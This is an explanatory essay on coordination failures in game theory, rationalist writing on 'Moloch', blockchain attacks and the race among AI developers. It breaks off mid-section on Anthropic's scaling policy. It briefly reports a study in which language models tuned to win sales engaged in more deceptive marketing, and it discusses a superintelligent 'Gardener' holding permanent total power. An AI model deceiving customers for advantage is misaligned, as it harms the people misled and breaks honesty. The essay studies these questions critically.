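# Moloch, coordination failure and collusion in crypto and AI safety writing

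## What a coordination failure is, and who was writing about it

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could reach only by acting together. Examples include fishing fleets that empty the sea they all depend on and two countries in an arms race that neither wanted. Economists and philosophers study these situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the 2010s, two groups of writers outside the universities took up the subject: the rationalists, a circle of bloggers with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, and the researchers behind Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly with nobody in charge. Writers in both groups used the name Moloch, which the blogger Scott Alexander had taken from an Allen Ginsberg poem, for the forces that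 lead people into coordination failures. The Ethereum researchers then added the worry that people who coordinate well among themselves can harm everyone they leave out.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Most discussions start from the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran it as an experiment at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If neither confesses, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

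The table gives the payoffs for each pair of choices, with silence as cooperating and confession as defecting. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) used these payoffs in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. Higher is better, and your own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

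You do better by defecting whatever your partner does, earning 4 instead of 3 if they cooperate and 2 instead of 1 if they defect. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both defect and get 2, when you could both have had 3 by cooperating. Any game has this structure if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

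A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could move from 3 to 4 by defecting. Talking beforehand does not help much, because two robbers who promised each other silence would each still do better by breaking the promise.

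The stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, looks similar but works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms sets the payoff for hunting hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag at 4, and hunting stag alone at 0. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt hare and one where both hunt stag, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone. Cooperation is therefore stable once it exists, and the obstacle to reaching it is doubt about the other hunter. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better bet only for a hunter who thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above three in four. A hunter who has no idea and assumes even odds expects 2 from hunting stag, and so chooses the hare, which is worth 3.

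The more people a joint project needs, the harder it is to trust that all of them will do their part. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand people could never manage it. Skyrms's payoffs show why, if we suppose that the hunt fails when a single person wanders off. With ten companions, you would need to think each of them more than 97% reliable before the stag was worth the risk. With 999 companions, you would need to think each more than 99.9% reliable.

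It can be hard to tell from the outside which game people are in. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone turns the boat in circles. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, there is no problem, because each will row whatever the other does. Without the dinner, the second arrangement is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each man would rather let the other do the work.

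The difference matters because the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine for defectors or an enforceable contract. In a stag hunt, the payoffs are already good enough, and the players only need assurance that the others will cooperate. Inspections or a public commitment may be enough. A campaigner who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will collect sincere promises that people then break. The opposite mistake leads to heavy enforcement when simple communication would have been enough.

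One remedy can also lead into the other problem. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, so that a game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until someone betrays them earn 7.5 each. Someone who betrays such a player earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, which comes to 7. Betrayal has stopped paying. But two players who always defect earn 5 each, and a cooperator who runs into a defector gets only 4, so universal defection is stable too. The prospect of future dealings has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Skyrms points out, and the players still have to trust each other. (If the chance of another round is below one half, it remains a prisoner's dilemma.)

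Trust is fragile in these models. In a large population whose members meet at random and occasionally make mistakes, nearly everyone hunts hare nearly all the time. Stag hunting does better when people can choose their partners. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, hunters tend to return to partners with whom they have done well, so the stag hunters end up hunting together. If this sorting happens fast enough, the hare hunters see them prosper and copy them. The hare hunters lose nothing by being excluded, since a hare is worth 3 whoever their partner is. The Ethereum researchers later worried about cases where the people outside the group do lose.

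Both games have versions for many players. A public good is something people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air or national defence, so each is tempted to free ride by letting the others pay. If ten people can each put $10 into a pot that triples and is then shared equally, everyone finishes with $30 when all contribute and $10 when nobody does, yet each contribution returns only $3 to the person who made it. The tragedy of the commons, which Garrett Hardin described in *Science* in 1968, concerns a shared resource that people use up. Each herdsman who adds a cow to an open pasture keeps all the income but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herds grow until the pasture fails. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to a case much worse than ordinary free riding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. When all countries but one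 disarm, the holdout can subjugate the rest, who are then worse off than if nobody had disarmed. Anyone who proposes mutual restraint between armed rivals has to deal with that possibility.

Economists often reserve the term "coordination failure" for the stag hunt. The reference entry *Coordination Failure* traces such failures to uncertainty about what others will do and explicitly excludes conflicts of interest. The bloggers and the Ethereum researchers also apply the term to prisoner's dilemmas. This wider sense is useful because the two games are so hard to tell apart in practice, but it does not indicate which remedy a given case needs.

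### The rationalists

The rationalist movement grew out of blogs about how to reason better. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material, and Scott Alexander soon became a regular contributor. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which works on the risks of very capable AI. Ever since, LessWrong's readership has overlapped heavily with the field of AI safety, especially people who think AI could cause human extinction.

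Around 2013 the group spread out. By LessWrong's own account, Yudkowsky turned from community-building to AI research, and prominent writers left for personal blogs to develop their own voice. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, started Slate Star Codex in 2013, and it became one of the movement's main meeting places. In a 2014 essay there, he gave the name Moloch to multipolar traps, in which many competitors must each give up something they value or lose to those who do.

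### Ethereum and cryptoeconomics

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, often describes a blockchain as a "world computer". Bitcoin mainly records who owns which coins, while Ethereum also stores and runs programs. These programs are called smart contracts, a term Nick Szabo coined in the 1990s, and they execute automatically when their conditions are met. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on ethereum.org, compares them to a vending machine, which hands over a drink once you have paid and needs no shopkeeper. In the guide's example, Alice bets Bob $10 that she will win a bicycle race, she wins, and Bob refuses to pay. If both had put their money into a smart contract beforehand, Bob could not have refused to pay, although someone would still have had to tell the program who won.

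Smart contracts have an obvious appeal for anyone who thinks about prisoner's dilemmas, because they let players change their own payoffs without a court or a government. Suppose that each player in the table above first locks up a deposit worth 2, and that a smart contract destroys the deposit of anyone who defects. Defecting then yields 2 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of 2 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. This works only where the contract can detect a defection.

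A ledger without an owner has its own coordination problem, because all the computers that hold a copy must agree on which payments happened and in what order. Otherwise a cheat could spend the same coin twice. Bitcoin's miners race to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions, called a block, and earns new coins. When there are competing versions of the record, miners follow the chain with the most computing work behind it. In a 51% attack, someone who controls more than half of the computing power can extend their chain faster than everyone else. They can then reverse their own recent payments, spend the money again and keep other people's transactions out. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, described the system in *The Bitcoin Whitepaper* as safe while most computing power belongs to "nodes that are not cooperating to attack the network".

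Ethereum dropped mining in September 2022 and now relies on validators. As ethereum.org explains in *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a validator deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and then checks new blocks and votes on them. Every twelve seconds the software picks one validator at random to propose a block. Validators who propose two conflicting blocks or cast contradictory votes lose some or all of their deposit. The penalty rises with the number of validators caught at around the same time, from about 1% of the deposit for a lone offender up to all of it in a mass offence, so validators can lose far more for misbehaving together than for misbehaving alone.

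An attacker's power now depends on the share of deposits behind the attack. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the same site, more than a third is enough to stop the network from finalising transactions. More than half lets the attacker censor transactions and reorder recent ones, and two thirds lets the attacker rewrite the blockchain's history as well. Even then, nobody can create ether out of nothing or empty a stranger's account, because every computer on the network checks each transaction against the rules. As a last defence, honest users can agree to abandon the attacker's version and continue on a fork, a copy of the blockchain that leaves out the attacker's deposit. This is hard to coordinate, and the guide warns that some users would lose by it and others would resist.

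Several people can hold the majority between them. In *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything* (2018), an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Buterin observed that Bitcoin's users were trusting two mining pool operators, Jihan Wu and Wang Chun, not to team up. Wu then controlled the two largest pools, which together had 42% of Bitcoin's computing power.

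A more recent case shows that a minority of miners can damage a network without taking it over. In August 2025 Qubic, another blockchain network, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a privacy-focused currency that still uses miners. Qubic sold the Monero it mined and used some of the money to pay its miners bonuses. Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* and found that Qubic's share of blocks averaged about 23%. Its share reached 50% or more for a few short stretches, but never over a whole day. Qubic practised selfish mining, which means holding back finished blocks and releasing them at a chosen moment so that rivals' work goes to waste. Many more blocks than usual were discarded, but Qubic earned less than it would have by mining honestly. To counter the campaign, Monero's users monitored it and published hidden blocks when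 they could reconstruct them.

Buterin and colleagues call the study of such systems cryptoeconomics. In the conversation with Cowen, Buterin described it as ordinary economics under unusually tight constraints. The designer must write every rule as exact code, which can't forbid bribery the way a law can, because the program can't detect payments made outside the system. Participants are also anonymous, so the worst penalty is the loss of whatever they deposited. Nobody can jail them, and shunning them does no good when they can return under a new name. People who design rules under these conditions have to assume from the start that some participants will bribe each other and collude, which may be why Ethereum's researchers gave so much more attention to the dangers of cooperation than the rationalists did.

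Buterin has since applied both concerns to AI through defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, a programme for speeding up protective technology without concentrating power. The two concerns are hard to reconcile. Miners who join forces for a 51% attack have solved a stag hunt among themselves, since none of them could do it alone, each had to trust the others to take part, and all of them may profit, but the attack harms everyone else. Failing to coordinate may be behind many of the world's problems, but coordination can evidently cause problems too, and it would help to know beforehand which agreements will do so. By 2026 this had become a practical question for AI companies because of proposals that they slow down together.

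## Moloch and the multipolar trap

Among rationalists, the best-known case for seeing failed coordination behind the world's troubles is the essay behind the name Moloch. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, asked who keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. His answer came from Ginsberg's *Howl*, where Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for armies, prisons, banks and smokestacks. Commentators often read Ginsberg's Moloch as capitalism, which Alexander thought was a big part of it but too narrow. Nobody literally believes that a demon runs the world, he wrote, but imagining one helps people notice that no one is running it. (Ethereum developers later used the name for MolochDAO, a group that pools money for shared software.)

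The essay is long and full of poetry, but it contains an argument about multipolar traps that a reader can check step by step:

1. Competition keeps offering people the chance to give up something they value in exchange for an advantage.
2. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse lose out to them. Once everyone has done it, nobody is ahead any more and the value is gone.
3. Four things have slowed this down so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination.
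4. Technology weakens all four.
5. Human values will therefore survive only if something strong enough to stand above all competition protects them.

### The fish farms

His clearest example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique of free-market politics that he wrote in the early 2010s and reposted in 2017. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. Then somebody invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install one and earn $700 each.

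A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He now earns $999 a month and everyone else earns $699, so the others start to copy him. The table shows profits as more farms disconnect.

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
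| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. He also costs the other 999 farms $1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned at the start, yet none of them would gain by reconnecting alone.

In Alexander's story, Steve sees the problem when 400 farms have disconnected their filters, and he asks everyone to sign a pact to use them. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the others earn $699, and other farms start disconnecting their filters again. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. By these numbers, a reliable fine of $300 a month would be enough. Dividing the lake into private plots would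 not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

Mike's staying out of the pact matters less than the story suggests. The 999 signatories still earn $699 each, compared with nothing if everyone pollutes. The pact would leave its members better off even if only 301 farms joined. But every signatory can leave as easily as Mike stayed out, so the pact needs some way to hold them to it.

Artir (2015), in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, proposed a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign, with a court fining anyone who then breaks it. A farmer can no longer earn $999 by refusing to sign, because a single refusal stops the contract from taking effect and leaves everyone with nothing. The weakness, which Artir discusses, is that a farmer can demand payment for his signature. If he gets P dollars from each of the others, he earns 700 + 999P and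 they each earn 700 − P. Total profits stay at $700,000, but P could be anything up to almost $700, and all thousand farmers can make the same demand. Artir would leave it to the courts to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute.

Alexander had an answer to this kind of proposal. In the FAQ he imagined a town whose residents want to stop anyone from farming wasps. One holdout would ruin a voluntary contract, so the founders would have to make membership a condition of living there, collect dues and punish offenders. By then, he wrote, they would have reinvented government. Artir prefers the term "governance", for arrangements smaller and more specific than a state. The two hardly disagree about the lake, where both want an agreement and an outsider with the power to enforce it. They differ on how big the enforcer has to be, and Alexander ends up wanting an enormous one.

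### Fourteen examples under one name

The fish farms are one of fourteen examples in the essay. Alexander grouped them by how fierce the competition is. In ten, competition tends to destroy everything that competitors could trade away. In the other four, something limits the competition, but people still waste resources and can't stop. Sorting the examples by the kind of game groups them differently.

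| Kind of problem | Alexander's examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fish farms; sweatshop owners who would pay more if their rivals did; regions that cut taxes to attract business | A penalty or an enforceable contract |
| Arms race | Military spending; families who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools; degrees that mainly impress employers | Limits on all sides, with inspection |
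| Malthusian competition | Rats that overrun an island; farmers who displaced foragers; cancer | Permanent control of every newcomer |
| Stag hunt | Scientists who would adopt stricter methods if everyone did; citizens who enforce a rule they all hate | Assurance that others will switch too |
| Conflict of interest | Corporate welfare; Congress | Outvoting or buying off those who gain |

An arms race is a contest for relative position. If every country doubles its army, they all end up poorer and no safer. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if each country would arm even when sure that its rivals wouldn't, and a stag hunt if each arms only because it fears the others will. Alexander's dollar auction escalates similarly. The two highest bidders both pay, but only the higher one gets the dollar. Each keeps raising to avoid paying for nothing, so the bids can climb far beyond a dollar.

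In a thought experiment that Alexander developed from a remark by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, everyone in a country hates a rule but obeys it because they expect everyone else to. They must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help to kill anyone who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rule. If they all stopped at once, nobody would want to start again, so talking can help. Artir imagines somebody bringing up the rule at a family dinner. The family then asks its friends, and the news spreads that everyone else hates the rule too. Such conversations would do little for the fish farmers, because they already know that they would all be better off with filters.

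The rats are an unusual case because, like cancer cells, they don't have to decide anything to end up in the trap. A few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to look for food then leaves slightly more young than the others, and after enough generations there are no artists left. An agreement among the rats alive today would therefore fail unless somebody also enforced it on every later generation.

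Artir complained that Alexander had grouped ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the flaws of human biology together, making them look like one huge enemy. He also pointed out that nobody in a dollar auction is sacrificing a cherished value, and that corporations and their employees do want corporate welfare. The complaint is fair. A shared name helps stop people from looking for a villain where there is none, but it does little to identify remedies. It also makes it easy to go from being confident about the fish farms, which a modest fine would fix, to being just as confident in the far larger claim that competition will eventually destroy everything people care about.

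### Whether refusing to compete is fatal

That larger claim depends on how much competitors lose by refusing to make the sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), went through the fourteen examples and found the world much better off than they suggest. Coffee growers don't keep poisoning their customers, most countries spend a tolerable share of their income on their armies, plenty of local governments pass rules that businesses dislike, and scientists have begun to improve their use of statistics.

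In the follow-up post *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues that people who despair are picturing a market that hardly exists. In perfect competition, countless sellers offer identical goods, anyone can enter or leave, everyone has full information and transport is free. The price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and sellers have nothing left over for kindness or anything else. Mowshowitz agrees that such a market would destroy every value that sellers don't compete on, but since much value plainly survives, he infers that real competition is mostly imperfect.

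The fish farm example supports his point. A farm that keeps its filter earns less than its polluting neighbours from the start, but it stays in profit until 700 of them have disconnected theirs.

Mowshowitz recognises that some markets are worse than perfect competition. Ride-hailing firms, for example, lose money because each entered hoping to dominate later and cannot easily leave. But he doubts a total trap could last, because people under that much pressure stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms, and eventually a shock brings the system down.

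The evidence on particular races to the bottom is mixed. Artir cites studies that found none in air pollution or environmental certification, and one that found a race in employment protection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou optimised language models to win over simulated customers, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. This result supports the first step of Alexander's argument, that giving up a value such as honesty can bring an advantage, but it cannot show how far lawsuits and lost reputations would restrain a real seller.

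Artir's main objection, which is about people rather than markets, is that Alexander seems to assume everyone is completely selfish. Artir wrote that assuming 95% selfishness would nearly be enough. We can check this with the lake example. Suppose a farmer cares about a dollar in someone else's pocket as much as five cents in his own. Disconnecting his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999, which he feels as a loss of about $50, so he disconnects. He would leave the filter on only if he valued other people's dollars at about 30 cents or more.

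But suppose a farmer could make one polluter reconnect his filter by reporting him. A wholly selfish farmer would accept up to $1 a month of trouble to do that, because he gains only $1 from the cleaner water. The farmer who is 95% selfish would accept about $36, even after allowing for the polluter's loss, because 998 other farms gain as well. A little altruism may therefore be enough to make people watch each other, even if it is too weak to make them behave well when nobody is watching.

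That is close to what the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in the field. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that looked after a shared resource for decades or centuries without selling it off or handing it to a central government. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots. Each then moved along by one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. To cheat, a fisher had to take a good spot on another fisher's assigned day, when that person would be there to object.

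The FAQ rejects the hope that fishermen will cooperate voluntarily ("Empirically, no") and cites the collapse of the northern cod off Canada. Ostrom's cases show that fishermen sometimes do cooperate. The cod are also an awkward example, because Canada's government had been setting quotas for them since the 1970s, and the quotas were too high.

Ostrom also recorded failures, including other Turkish fisheries. The groups that succeeded were mostly stable, knew exactly who belonged, and could keep strangers out. A commenter on Artir's essay cited another of Ostrom's cases, the fishers of Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, who regard eleven miles of coast as their own and defend it against outsiders. The commenter called this coercion. It is hard to see how rival companies or states spread across the world could manage in the same way when new competitors keep appearing.

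### What technology does to the brakes

Alexander never denied that much of value has survived. He is pessimistic mainly about the future, because he thinks the four brakes on competition depend on technology staying limited.

Alexander compares spare resources to a dead whale that sinks to the sea floor. The first animals to find it feast until others arrive, multiply and finish the food. He thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. It lasts only while wealth grows faster than population. Minds that ran on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would soon be back at subsistence.

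Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner gains nothing by working people until they collapse, and a woman can have only about one baby every nine months. Drugs, tracking devices and robots would loosen such limits. Alexander, following the historian John Moes, suggested that slavery in the American South was so harsh that it was probably inefficient. Artir replied that economic historians now mostly think it was efficient. If he is right, this limit restrained slave owners less than Alexander supposed.

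Alexander illustrates the need to please people with a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. However ruthless its owner, it has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. A toxic pesticide that customers don't know about would remove the first constraint, and a coffee-picking robot would remove the second. Artir answers that laboratories and lawsuits will expose the pesticide, and that the workers can find something else to do. The second answer holds only while people can still do something that machines can't do more cheaply. Alexander fears the point at which companies no longer need people as workers. Without wages, people could buy little, so companies would hardly need them as customers either.

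Coordination is the only brake that technology might also strengthen, since the internet makes it easier to organise. But Alexander worried that people were building "untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling products" to get around incompetent governments. He thought that after an attack with an engineered disease, society might badly want to stop certain sales but be unable to. The worry applies to blockchains in particular, since their designers try to make them hard for anyone to shut down. If a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, held more than half of the world's power, no coalition could control it.

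The critics concede a good deal on these long-term questions. Mowshowitz's reassurance does not cover very capable AI, and he allows that the shocks that break up bad systems might stop coming in a technologically advanced and unchanging future. Artir leaves digital minds and superintelligence as unsolved problems, although he suggests that rights could restrain digital minds as they restrain people now. The replies weaken the essay's description of the present much more than its forecast.

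Alexander's views also shifted somewhat. When he reposted the FAQ in 2017, he noted that it no longer fully reflected his views, though he did not think any of it was outright false. *Studies On Slack* (2020) uses Mowshowitz's term "slack" for the absence of competition and argues that the best results come from a balance between slack and competition. A complex organ such as an eye may need several mutations that are useless until they are combined, and under total competition the animals that carry the first ones die out before the others appear. The fiercest competition may therefore fail to produce the strongest competitors.

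### The Gardener

One version of Alexander's essay opens with a list of what he had been reading that month: Ginsberg's poem, Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and "On Gnon" by the philosopher Nick Land. From Bostrom he took the idea of digital minds that multiply until they can barely afford to exist. He also took the fear that competition could eventually eliminate consciousness and leave an economy full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

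Bostrom also argued that a machine that can design better machines might improve so quickly that it leaves every rival behind. It could then become a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world, able to prevent any challenge to itself. Much of Bostrom's book is about how badly this could go, but Alexander also saw it as a possible way out of the multipolar trap.

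Land had drawn a very different lesson from similar premises. He argued that people should comply with Gnon, his name for the pressures that punish societies for defying natural law, formed from the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" read backwards. Alexander took these pressures seriously but refused to obey them. He pointed out that evolution produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, and that a custom that helps a society conquer its neighbours may be just as cruel. Obedience would not make anyone safe either, because no one can strike a binding deal with a blind process. He thought Land had missed the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, whatever wins the competition need not be wise or good.

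Alexander had more sympathy for a plan by the blogger Warg Franklin, who wanted a strong hierarchical state to shut out destructive competition within its borders. Alexander called the danger of multipolar traps the strongest argument for authoritarianism he knew. In theory, a monarch has already won every contest and can ignore incentives. But this walled garden would still have neighbours, and it would have to either match their armies and industries or spend more and more on its wall. Alexander concluded that the garden has to include everything, and that humanity should "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". By a Gardener he meant a superintelligent machine.

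Several readers objected that no monarch stands above competition. Rulers depend on generals, officials and rich supporters who could back someone else, and, as Artir noted, they also compete with other rulers. A Gardener with machines for soldiers and clerks would not need human supporters. This would help it withstand competition, but nobody could remove it if its values were wrong. Alexander described human politics as a tradeoff between discoordination and tyranny, and warned that putting a single person in charge risks getting Stalin. With the Gardener, he accepts total and permanent concentration of power, provided that its makers get its values right beforehand.

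Alexander's argument may not require so much. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers a world democracy, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Someone who accepts all of Alexander's earlier steps could therefore ask for binding rules on only a few very dangerous activities. In *Moloch*, a response to the essay, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that a small amount of coordination could greatly improve some of the nightmare outcomes. Artir hopes for many overlapping institutions and some altruism.

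Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* takes a middle position. It recommends distributing power widely, because the more people share it, the more they can gain by jointly funding things they all value. But it warns against governance so fragmented that people cannot make such deals. Under each of these alternatives, more people could correct a mistake than under the Gardener, but more people could also break the rules.

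Another problem with the Gardener is that its builders would compete to create it, even though it is meant to end all competition. Whoever builds the first superintelligence may get to choose its values, so people who find Alexander's argument convincing have a reason to build one before anyone they trust less.

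## The AI race as a multipolar trap

Developers who think advanced AI could be catastrophic may still have a reason to hurry, because if a less careful rival builds it first, their own restraint will have protected nobody. Every developer can reason this way about the others and cut a little more from testing and security to keep up. AI safety writers call this a race to the bottom, a multipolar trap in which competitors give up safety. Unlike fish farmers, who can reconnect their filters after all of them have disconnected them, a developer who loses control of a very capable machine may be unable to undo the mistake.

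### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of this worry a year before Alexander's essay. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts.

Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

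A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the less recklessness affects who wins. If µ is 10, two teams typically differ in skill by about three points, and a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, the more reckless team usually wins, regardless of its skill.

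Suppose two teams have µ and e both at 1, and neither knows how skilled anyone is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time without disaster and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.82, it wins two races in three. Although 18% of those wins end in disaster, its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The careful team's payoff falls to 0.33, so it has a reason to cut too. In equilibrium, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, each expects a payoff of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

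The general formula for n teams comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

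The table gives the chance of disaster in four races, calculated from the formulas with µ set to 1. The columns differ in what the teams know about skill.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own skill | All know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

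More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as one would expect, but, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge. A team that knows nothing about its own skill has a fair chance of winning and is reluctant to risk it, while a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. When everyone's skill is public, the runner-up will drop its precautions to overtake the leader unless the leader drops some first. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. AI companies today are probably closest to this case, because rivals can test the models they sell.

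Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust through shared technology and joint projects, and steering research towards methods where recklessness brings little advantage. Mergers would also leave fewer people in control of the result, a drawback the model does not include.

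The model shows that careful people can end up in a dangerous race without anyone wanting a disaster. It can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, because nobody knows the true values of µ and e. It also assumes a single finish line, teams that judge the risks correctly, and no way to make or enforce an agreement.

### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, drop some of these assumptions. All three then worked at OpenAI. They call the race a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that do so can still compete in everything else.

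Their definition is deliberately loose, so that it covers both prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts.

Drug companies also gain by getting to market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI. Neither customers nor regulators can easily tell how safe a system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company could pay.

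Five things make a company more willing to cooperate:

- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It expects to gain a lot if everyone does.
- It would lose little by being the only careful one.
- It would gain little by exploiting a careful rival.
- It thinks that a race in which everyone is careless would go badly for it.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma table shows how these factors work together. In it, a company earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator, so it defects however much it trusts its rival. Suppose that liability law cuts the 4 to 2.5. Cooperating is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to cooperate as well. If a subsidy also raises the payoff of a company that cooperates alone from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 50%. Neither measure forces anyone to cooperate, but together they give a company reason to cooperate if it trusts its rival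 enough.

Information looks more helpful here than in the earlier model. A company that lets outsiders see how it works gives its rivals a reason to trust it, and that trust can lead to more trust. The two results are compatible because the harmful information in the earlier model is about how close rivals are to winning, while the helpful information here is about how careful they are. In practice, inspectors may find it hard to reveal how careful a company is without also revealing how close it is to winning.

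Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. The American nuclear industry's inspection body seems to have worked better than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose penalties. This supports Alexander's view that a pact needs someone to enforce it, although the enforcer can be a fairly ordinary agency.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the race may not be a trap. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but in many industries latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also have no endpoint, in which case developers would expect to keep dealing with each other, and that would make cooperation easier. If progress becomes very fast, though, there may be too few future dealings for that to work.

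### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said openly that it would not bind itself to stop alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

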